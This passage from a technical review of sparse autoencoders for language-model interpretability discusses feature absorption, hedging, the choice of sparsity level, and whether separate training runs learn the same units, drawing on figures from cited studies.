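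In both studies, explained variance is a poor guide to recovery and no design recovers all the true components, but they don't settle which design is best. The benchmark is also useful for checking other measures. The 35 synthetic autoencoders in Chanin's audit were trained on it, with five designs at seven levels of L0 each.

### Absorption

When components are nested, sparsity favors absorption, the error in general units that SAEBench tests for. Suppose a specific feature s occurs only when a general feature g is present, and in 20% of those cases. The table shows two dictionaries that reconstruct every input perfectly.

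| Input | Active units, separate dictionary | Active units, merged dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| g alone (80%) | g | g |
| g and s (20%) | g, s | g + s |
| Average number active | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The merged dictionary has a unit whose vector is the sum of both features, so the unit for g can stay inactive when s is present. The average L0 falls from 1.2 to 1.0 and reconstruction is no worse, but the unit for g is now inactive in 20% of the cases it seems to represent. An L1 penalty also favors the merger, for the same reason as with the paired sources in the second section. TopK has no penalty, but the merger frees one of its k places for another unit that can reduce the error.

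*A is for Absorption* tested these proportions in a toy model with four features. The general feature appeared in 25% of inputs and the specific one in 5%. The autoencoder had four units and an L1 penalty. The general feature's unit had the correct dictionary vector, but the encoder switched the unit off whenever the specific feature was present. The dictionary vector of the specific feature's unit was the sum of the two features' vectors. The autoencoder perfectly learned the other two features, which were independent.

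To look for the same error in a language model, the researchers used the first letters of words, since the right answer is always known. They trained a logistic regression for each letter on activations of Gemma-2-2B, then looked in publicly released autoencoders with about 16,000 or 65,000 units for the unit whose encoder weights were most similar to the regression's. None of the autoencoders matched the logistic regressions at identifying first letters. Autoencoders with a low L0 tended to have letter units with high precision and low recall, and those with a high L0 tended to have the reverse.

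One autoencoder had a unit for words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It was active on most such words but not on "short", where a second unit, which responds to various spellings of "short", was active instead. The second unit's dictionary vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction for S, about a fifth of the first unit's, but its activation on "short" was about five times as large. It therefore added about as much of the S direction as the first unit would have.

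The researchers then asked the model for the first letter of "short" and switched off one unit at a time. Switching off the "short" unit had by far the largest effect on the answer. After they removed the S direction from that unit's dictionary vector, switching the unit off no longer had a significant effect. This is good evidence that the model was getting the letter from that unit, and that the unit's similarity to the S direction wasn't a coincidence.

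They also measured how often this happens. A word counts as a case of absorption if three conditions hold:

- The logistic regression recognizes its first letter, but all the main units for that letter are silent.
- One unit matters far more than any other for the model's answer.
- That unit's vector points at least slightly in the letter's direction.

The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the logistic regression gets right. It was above zero in every autoencoder tested, including TopK ones trained on Llama 3.2 1B, and it rose with wider dictionaries and lower L0. The true rate is probably higher, because the definition leaves out cases where several units share the absorbed feature or the main unit is only weakly active.

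### Splitting

A feature can also be split among several units that together cover all its cases. In one of the Gemma autoencoders, one unit was active on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on those starting with a capital "L". *A is for Absorption* detects such splits by training a classifier on the best unit for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. If an additional unit raises the classifier's F1 score by more than 0.03, it counts as part of a split. Splits were more common in sparser autoencoders.

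Splitting is less of a problem than absorption, because both units are easy to recognize and together they cover the letter. Whether two units are more useful than one depends on whether capitals matter for the purpose. But a harmless split is hard to tell from absorption when looking at units one by one, because a unit that activates on words starting with S but not on "short" looks much like one that activates on all words starting with S.

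More splitting also doesn't guarantee clean units. Zhang and colleagues proved a geometric limit on groups of ReLU units that holds for any dictionary width, so a group that is active for all dogs can't exclude other animals whose activations lie between those of the dogs.

### Too few units: hedging

One remedy for absorption is a smaller dictionary with no room for units like "short", but this causes another error, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied in *Feature Hedging* using autoencoders with a single unit.

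Take the features g and s again, both with strength 1 and perpendicular to each other, and suppose there is only one unit. It ought to represent g and ignore s. If its vector is g, the squared error is 0 when g is alone and 1 when s is also present, so the average is 0.2. If its vector is g + 0.2s and its activation is still 1, the average error is

0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16

This is lower, so training mixes some of s into the unit. In the experiment, the unit contained about a quarter as much of s as of g. A stronger L1 penalty did not help. Because s never occurs without g, mixing it in doesn't make the unit active more often.

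This can also happen when the features aren't nested. When s was more likely if g was present, the unit still contained some of s, although a strong enough L1 penalty could now prevent this. When s was less likely if g was present, the unit contained a negative amount of s, and a stronger penalty made no difference. If the two features were independent, the unit learned g correctly. With a unit for each feature, the autoencoder learned both correctly despite the correlation, as long as they weren't nested.

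| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| What rewards it | Sparsity | Accurate reconstruction |
| Which features it affects | Nested ones | Any correlated ones |
| Do both features have a unit? | Yes | No, only one does |
| Effect of a wider dictionary | Gets worse | Gets better |

To detect hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 units to a trained autoencoder and continued training. If an old unit's vector had contained part of a feature that now has its own unit, that vector should move away from the feature. They measured how far the old vectors moved along the directions of the new ones, and subtracted the movement along random directions.

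On Gemma-2-2B, this measure was much higher for dictionaries of up to 4,096 units than for larger ones, but it was still above zero at 65,536 units, the largest size tested. In one example, a single added unit came to respond to style sheets in web pages. The old unit that changed the most along the new unit's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute mainly used for linking style sheets. The old unit seems to have been a general one that lost a specific feature it had been carrying.

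### What nested dictionaries cure and cost

Changing the width of an ordinary dictionary only exchanges one error for the other. A Matryoshka autoencoder tries to combine a narrow dictionary with a wide one by adding up the reconstruction errors of its nested sets of units:

loss = ‖x − x̂₁₂₈‖² + ‖x − x̂₅₁₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

Here x̂₁₂₈ is the reconstruction from the first 128 units only, and x̂ₘ uses all of them. The sizes vary between studies.

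Suppose the first set has a unit for g but none for s. If this unit were inactive when s is present, as in absorption, the first reconstruction would lack g in those cases. The unit therefore has to stay active, even though a later unit could represent g. This is why Matryoshka autoencoders have low absorption rates. But the first set is a narrow dictionary, so the best vector for its unit is again a mixture such as g + 0.2s, and hedging increases.

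Chanin and colleagues point out that absorption makes the encoder activate the general unit less when the specific feature is present, whereas hedging makes it activate the unit more. They therefore gave the error of the smaller sets an adjustable weight. In a toy model with one general feature and three specific ones, a weight of zero led to absorption and a very large weight led to hedging. With a weight of 0.25, the two effects roughly cancelled and the units were almost perfect.

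The researchers trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B with five nested sets, giving each set 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. These did better than both the ordinary and standard Matryoshka designs in probing, splitting and targeted probe perturbation. The perturbation result is weak evidence, since Chanin later found that metric unrelated to a dictionary's true quality. Spurious correlation removal worked better with higher weights, for reasons the researchers couldn't explain. They also don't expect one set of weights to suit every feature, because the right balance depends on how often the features occur together.

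Matryoshka autoencoders also reconstruct worse than most other designs, both on language models and in SynthSAEBench. At an L0 of 15, many of their units in SynthSAEBench were almost never active. In Korznikov and colleagues' test with unequal component frequencies, Matryoshka autoencoders recovered a few more components of medium frequency but missed some of the most frequent ones.

### Too few active units: the wrong k

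Even a dictionary with a unit for every component can learn the wrong ones if k is wrong. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, generated data from 50 perpendicular components in 100 dimensions. The components were correlated, and 11 of them were present on average. They trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 50 units and three values of k:

- With k = 11, the autoencoder recovered the components exactly.
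- With k = 18, some units were mixtures, but many were still correct.
- With k = 5, every unit was a mixture.

The cause is much the same as in hedging. With k = 5, most of the components present can't have their own active unit, so each active unit reduces the error by including parts of the components that tend to accompany its own. It also includes negative parts of components that tend to be absent when its own is present, so a unit for French poetry might include a negative part of the Harry Potter component.

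At k = 5, the trained autoencoder had a squared error of 2.73, while one built from the true components had an error of 4.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when k is too low, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error. Training therefore moves away from it even if it starts there.

This is a serious problem for the usual way of comparing designs, which is to plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the lower curve. A method that always found the true components could look worse than its competitors on such a plot.

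Whether k rises or falls during training also matters. The autoencoder still recovered the components when k started at 20 and fell to 11, but many units never matched a true component when k started at 2 and rose to 11. This is another argument for Makhzani and Frey's practice of starting with a large k and lowering it.

One proposed way to find the right k without knowing the components is to train autoencoders with different values of k and, for each one, average |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs of dictionary vectors. This average rises when many units contain parts of the same components, so the right k should be near the value where it is lowest. In the toy model, the minimum was at the true value of 11.

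For Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B, with 32,768 units, the average similarity rose sharply when k fell below about 200. Probing with several units also worked best when k was near 200. Many published autoencoders have an L0 below 100, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most are too sparse.

The method is better at ruling out bad values of k than at finding the best one. In one layer of Gemma, the similarity hardly changed over a wide range of k, and it was lowest at a different k from the one where probing worked best. There may also be no single right k. At k = 750, some of Gemma's units seemed to have become cleaner and others more mixed, probably because BatchTopK uses one threshold for all units when the right threshold differs between them.

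### Units that TopK silences

A higher k also has a disadvantage, at least in TopK autoencoders. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether units stay active when a text is paraphrased. A unit's sensitivity is the probability that it is active for a paraphrase, given that it was active for the original.

TopK autoencoders were trained on GPT-2 with three widths and three values of k. The table gives the average sensitivity of their rare units, defined as those active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, for each value of k and each width.

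| k | Sensitivity | Width | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 3,072 | 0.575 |
| 64 | 0.591 | 6,144 | 0.589 |
| 128 | 0.497 | 12,288 | 0.570 |

At k = 128, paraphrasing the input turned off a typical rare unit about half the time, even though reconstruction had improved. Width made hardly any difference. Units active on at least half of all inputs were much more stable, with sensitivities above 0.95 from the smallest autoencoder to the largest.

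Huang and colleagues explain the losses by how close a unit's output is to the cutoff between the k selected units and the rest. With a large k, the outputs near the cutoff are close together, so a small change in the input can reorder them. The last selected unit and the first rejected one differed by less than 0.01 for 10% of inputs at k = 32 and for 54% at k = 128. Units nearest the cutoff dropped out for 94% of paraphrases, and those furthest from it for 0.6%. Zhang and colleagues call this rank interference, because a unit with a positive output is set to zero only because others rank higher.

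The rare units at k = 128 may be a different group from those at k = 32, but this is probably not the main reason the sensitivity differs. Quadrupling k makes the average unit active about four times as often, so other units fall within the range of 0.5% to 5%. However, quadrupling the width has the opposite effect on frequency and barely changed the sensitivity.

Some of the losses may not be errors, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. Some rare units respond to a particular word or construction, and these should be inactive when the paraphrase omits it. The autoencoders were also trained on only 10 million tokens, compared with hundreds of millions in most of the other studies here.

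Their repair adds a term to the training loss that penalizes the autoencoder when a unit that was active for a text ranks below its closest competitors for a paraphrase of that text. This raised the sensitivity of rare units by 8.8 percentage points on new texts, with little change in reconstruction or in the number of units in use. The gain recovers slightly more than half of the average drop in sensitivity between k = 32 and k = 128.

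These results are consistent with the finding that k is often too low, because a unit can have the right direction and still be unreliable near the cutoff. Raising k to 200 in a TopK autoencoder might therefore produce units that are cleaner but active less consistently. BatchTopK and JumpReLU don't rank units within each input after training, so they may behave differently, although a unit whose output is close to a fixed threshold could also drop out easily.

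### Problems hidden by averages

Most evaluations count every unit equally, although a few units account for much of the activity. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that a dictionary should be judged as a whole, by whether its units can serve as the basic parts of an explanation. They derive five requirements:

- Each unit stands for one concept.
- No two units stand for the same concept.
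- The units together cover all the concepts.
- No units are dead.
- Few units are active for any one input.

The first two concern single units or pairs, so someone has to decide how to combine them into a score for the dictionary. Zhang and Wang take account of a unit's dominance, which is its share of the total activation for an input:

dominance of unit i = |zᵢ| / (|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

If three units are active at 6, 3 and 1, their dominances (their shares of the total activation) are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Across hundreds of autoencoders with 4,000 to 128,000 units each, the ten most frequently active units had a combined share of 7.8% in the median autoencoder and over 30% in some.

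The dominant units were consistently less interpretable than the others, and more of them had near-duplicates among the dictionary vectors. An autoencoder can therefore have a high average interpretability score even when the units that contribute most to a typical code are polysemantic or redundant.

A unit with a large share of the activation doesn't necessarily have a large effect on the language model's output, and Zhang and Wang say that meeting their requirements is not enough to support causal claims. They also found that sparser autoencoders tend to have more dominant units, in 17 of 18 combinations of width and design for GPT-2 Small. They ask whether stronger sparsity breaks activations into finer parts or mostly concentrates them in fewer units. Some of this trend is arithmetic, because if all active units were equally strong, each would have a share of 5% at an L0 of 20 and 0.5%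 at an L0 of 200.

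## Do separate training runs find the same units?

Autoencoder training starts from random weights. If the units were the components of the data, two runs that differ only in their starting weights should learn the same units, perhaps in a different order. Researchers can check this without knowing the true components. But agreement would not prove that the units are right. For example, absorption lowers the training loss whatever the starting weights, so every run might learn the same merged unit.

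### Matching units across runs

The order of the units is arbitrary, so researchers must first pair them, usually by the cosine similarity of their dictionary vectors. One method pairs each unit with its nearest neighbour in the other run, even if several units get the same partner. Another uses the Hungarian algorithm to give every unit its own partner and maximize the total similarity. The table shows the similarities between two units from run A and two from run B.

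| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.1 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, for an average similarity of 0.875. One-to-one matching pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for an average of 0.825. In real dictionaries the two methods give almost the same results.

Most studies count a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 as a match. This threshold is far above chance, since the nearest of 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions would have a cosine similarity of about 0.15. But it allows an angle of up to 46 degrees, so matched vectors can differ a lot.

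Published figures are hard to compare because they summarize the matches differently. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average similarity to the nearest neighbour, the share of units with similarity above 0.7, and a stricter share that also takes the encoder into account.

### How many units recur?

Paulo and Belrose (2025) used a stricter measure of sharing in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They matched the encoder weights and the dictionary vectors separately, and counted a unit as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. They trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 units each on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only 42% of the units were shared. For autoencoders with about 131,000 units trained on Llama 3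 8B, 30% were shared.

Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a typical run's units appeared in none of the other eight. Larger dictionaries and higher values of k reduced the overlap, and longer training increased it. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty shared more units across runs than TopK ones, even at similar sparsity.

Many of the unshared units were interpretable. In an automated test of the units' descriptions, units found in more runs scored higher on average, but some unshared units also scored well. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and scored 0.865. The unit matched to it in the other run had a cosine similarity of about 0.10 with it and responded to something unrelated.

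*Position* reports a more optimistic result, an average matched similarity of about 0.80 for TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M. The average was 0.51 for the rarest units and 0.96 for the most frequent. TopK and BatchTopK were the most consistent of seven designs. Many units could still fail a strict test when the average is 0.80, and these dictionaries were half the size of Paulo and Belrose's. The researchers also chose each design's settings for the highest agreement.

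In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 units. For each unit, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had a dictionary vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. They call a unit stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. The table includes results for other designs on the same layer.

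| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.3% | 9.7% |

This supports Paulo and Belrose's finding that L1-trained autoencoders are more consistent than TopK ones, but the L1-trained ones also reconstruct worse. *Position* may have found the opposite ranking because its ReLU autoencoders had many rarely active units, which lowered their average consistency.

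### Dictionaries of different sizes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a larger dictionary contains the units of a smaller one plus some new ones. Working on GPT-2 Small with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 units, they inserted units from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. A unit that lowers the error adds information that the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that raises it probably duplicates something already there.

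Units whose nearest neighbour in the smaller dictionary had a cosine below 0.7 tended to reduce the error. Of the 1,536 units in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 units of the next smaller one. One of these 657 responded to "make sure", and its nearest neighbours had cosines of only about 0.3. The smaller dictionary was therefore incomplete, not just coarser.

The other units overlapped with existing ones. Some were narrower versions of a single unit, but others resembled several units at once, which suggests that the larger dictionary had combined them. Sparsity encourages such combinations when there are spare units.

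Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 dictionary vectors of the first. It had 2,304 units, with an average of four active for each vector. It broke a unit for Albert Einstein into units for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. To test these breakdowns, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the parts and had it choose the original unit from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

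Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its units can't be broken down further). They conclude that no single dictionary size gives such a set, because small dictionaries leave things out and large ones contain combinations of simpler units. They recommend choosing the size that works best for the task.

The evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete seems stronger than the evidence that units can be broken into smaller parts. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the dictionary vectors, so the Einstein unit may well contain something specific to Einstein that the listed parts miss. The results also don't rule out a canonical set that some other method could find, and Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether one exists.

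### How much of the disagreement is unfinished training?

Autoencoders can reconstruct well long before their units settle. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained autoencoders on a small transformer that had learned an arithmetic task modulo 113. The reconstruction error stopped improving by epoch 20 (20 passes through the data), but the average similarity between runs kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and leveled off at 0.73.

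Liu's final value of 0.73 was 2.44 times the value for random dictionaries, so the random value was about 0.30. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* also uses a random baseline. With limited compute, similarity between runs was within 1.5% of the random value, even though reconstruction seemed to have converged. Longer training made the dictionary vectors agree more, but agreement in the units' activations and effects lagged behind.

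Training on more data also increases the share of units that match. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) used Paulo and Belrose's strict criterion to compare autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For BatchTopK autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, the share of matched units rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million. For ReLU autoencoders, it rose from 28% to 47%. Reconstruction came close to the reference with much less data than matching did.

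These runs may not have had independent random starts. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give, the matched units have the same number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs began from the same weights. If so, the figures show the effect of data but may overstate how well independent runs would agree.

Gerasimov and colleagues varied the starting weights and trained on up to 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable units fell at first, then leveled off at about 8%. Longer training probably removes much, but not all, of the disagreement between short runs.

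### Different units in a shared subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues propose that many unstable units are different ways of dividing up the same region of activation space. They demonstrated this with 100 synthetic features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Autoencoders found the 80 in nearly every run. Each run also found the plane but divided it up differently, so a unit for one of the 20 reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time.

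In GPT-2, the dictionary vectors of unstable units were spread over fewer dimensions than those of stable units. The main directions of the unstable vectors in one run also fitted the unstable units of other runs well. However, these vectors still effectively occupied roughly 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, far more than the two of a plane. Runs might share this region only because GPT-2's activations vary most there. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't prove that every unstable unit arises this way.

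Removing unstable units did less damage to the language model than removing a quarter as many stable units. The comparison used fewer stable units because they are active more often. Unstable units also tended to respond to the surface form of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable units.

Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a randomly initialized GPT-2, and the share of stable units fell sharply. Automatic descriptions of these units could still score well, as Heap and colleagues had found for other random models. Agreement between runs therefore distinguished the trained model from the random one more reliably than automated interpretability scores did. Since units from a random model can score well, the good scores of Paulo and Belrose's unshared units are only weak evidence that those units represent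 something the model learned.

### Does removing matched units have the same effect?

Two units can have the same dictionary vector but be active for different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared the effects of removing each unit's contribution from a vision model. A matched pair passes if the two resulting changes in the model's output differ by at most half the size of the change from removing the original unit.

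Li tested 2,560 pairs in each of three main settings. The pass rate was 12% in layer 6 of DINOv2, 41% in layer 11 of SigLIP and 70% in layer 11 of DINOv2. The 70% result used 3,072 units. With 6,144 units in the same layer, the pass rate was 41%, which fits the finding that larger dictionaries are less consistent. No pair passed when the second autoencoder had random dictionary vectors or when Li shuffled the matches.

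In layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs of units with encoder and dictionary cosines above 0.7 still did not count as matches. These autoencoders were hardly sparse, with an average of 552 active units per image patch, and sparser ones might do better.

Li also tried replacing the matched unit with a weighted combination of all the units in the second autoencoder. This fixed at most 11 of the weakly matched pairs in any setting, so most of the weak matches can't be explained by one run splitting the other's unit into several. Even if two runs share a subspace, one run's units may not be able to replace the other's.

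### Artefacts, or samples from a larger stock?

Units that the runs don't share may be artefacts of random initialization. Alternatively, the data may have far more real features than the dictionary has units, with each run finding a different selection.

The second reading doesn't fit the data in its simplest form, where each run draws its units from the same stock of real features and every feature is equally likely to be drawn. If two runs with 32,768 units each share 42% of them, the stock would hold about 78,000 features, and a given unit would have a 58% chance of being absent from any other run. About 1% of units (0.58⁸) would then be absent from all eight other runs, but Paulo and Belrose found about 35%.

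The stock of features could instead be very uneven, with some that nearly every run finds and many that few runs find. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, about 1,600 units per run were unstable. If each represents a real feature that a run finds at most 5% of the time, there must be at least 1,600/0.05 = 32,000 such features, twice the size of the dictionary. That is possible, since many of these units respond to word fragments, which are numerous in text. But if runs divide up a shared subspace arbitrarily, the unstable units can be explained without such a large stock.

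On synthetic data, runs can disagree when the dictionary is too small or too large. In *Position*, autoencoders with 80 units for 800 true features had an average similarity of 0.75 to the true features and 0.60 to each other. With 160 units for 80 features, the averages were 0.95 and 0.77. The first average includes only one unit per true feature, while the second includes all 160 units, so the spare units may account for much of the gap.

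Both readings are probably right about some units. The stable units are hard to dismiss as artefacts, because they mostly disappear when the language model has random weights. Current evidence can't show whether a unit that almost never reappears is a rare feature or an arbitrary direction, even if the unit has a good description.

### Training and selecting for agreement

If units found by several runs are more likely to be real, one could train autoencoders to find the same units. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (Marks, Paren and colleagues, 2024) first tested the premise on synthetic data with 512 features in 256 dimensions. The more closely a unit matched one in another run, the more closely it tended to match a true feature (correlation 0.625). Exceptions included a cluster of rarely active units that agreed between runs but matched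 no true feature.

They then trained several autoencoders side by side, with a penalty for differences between their dictionaries, and restarted runs that had too many inactive units. This recovered more of the true features. On GPT-2 Small, it lowered the reconstruction error from 0.00160 to 0.00132 at k = 6 but raised it from 0.00105 to 0.00114 at k = 30. These autoencoders were trained on only 2 million tokens and reconstructed poorly. Inserting their reconstructions raised GPT-2's prediction loss from about 3 to about 10, so the results are weak evidence about well-trained autoencoders. Joint training also requires more computing power, and because its loss rewards agreement between autoencoders, that agreement is no longer independent evidence that a unit is real.

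Gerasimov and colleagues instead kept the runs independent and selected units afterward. They pooled the units of several autoencoders, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary of the usual size from the units most likely to reappear. After brief further training, this dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary autoencoder. A dictionary built from the least reproducible units did much worse.
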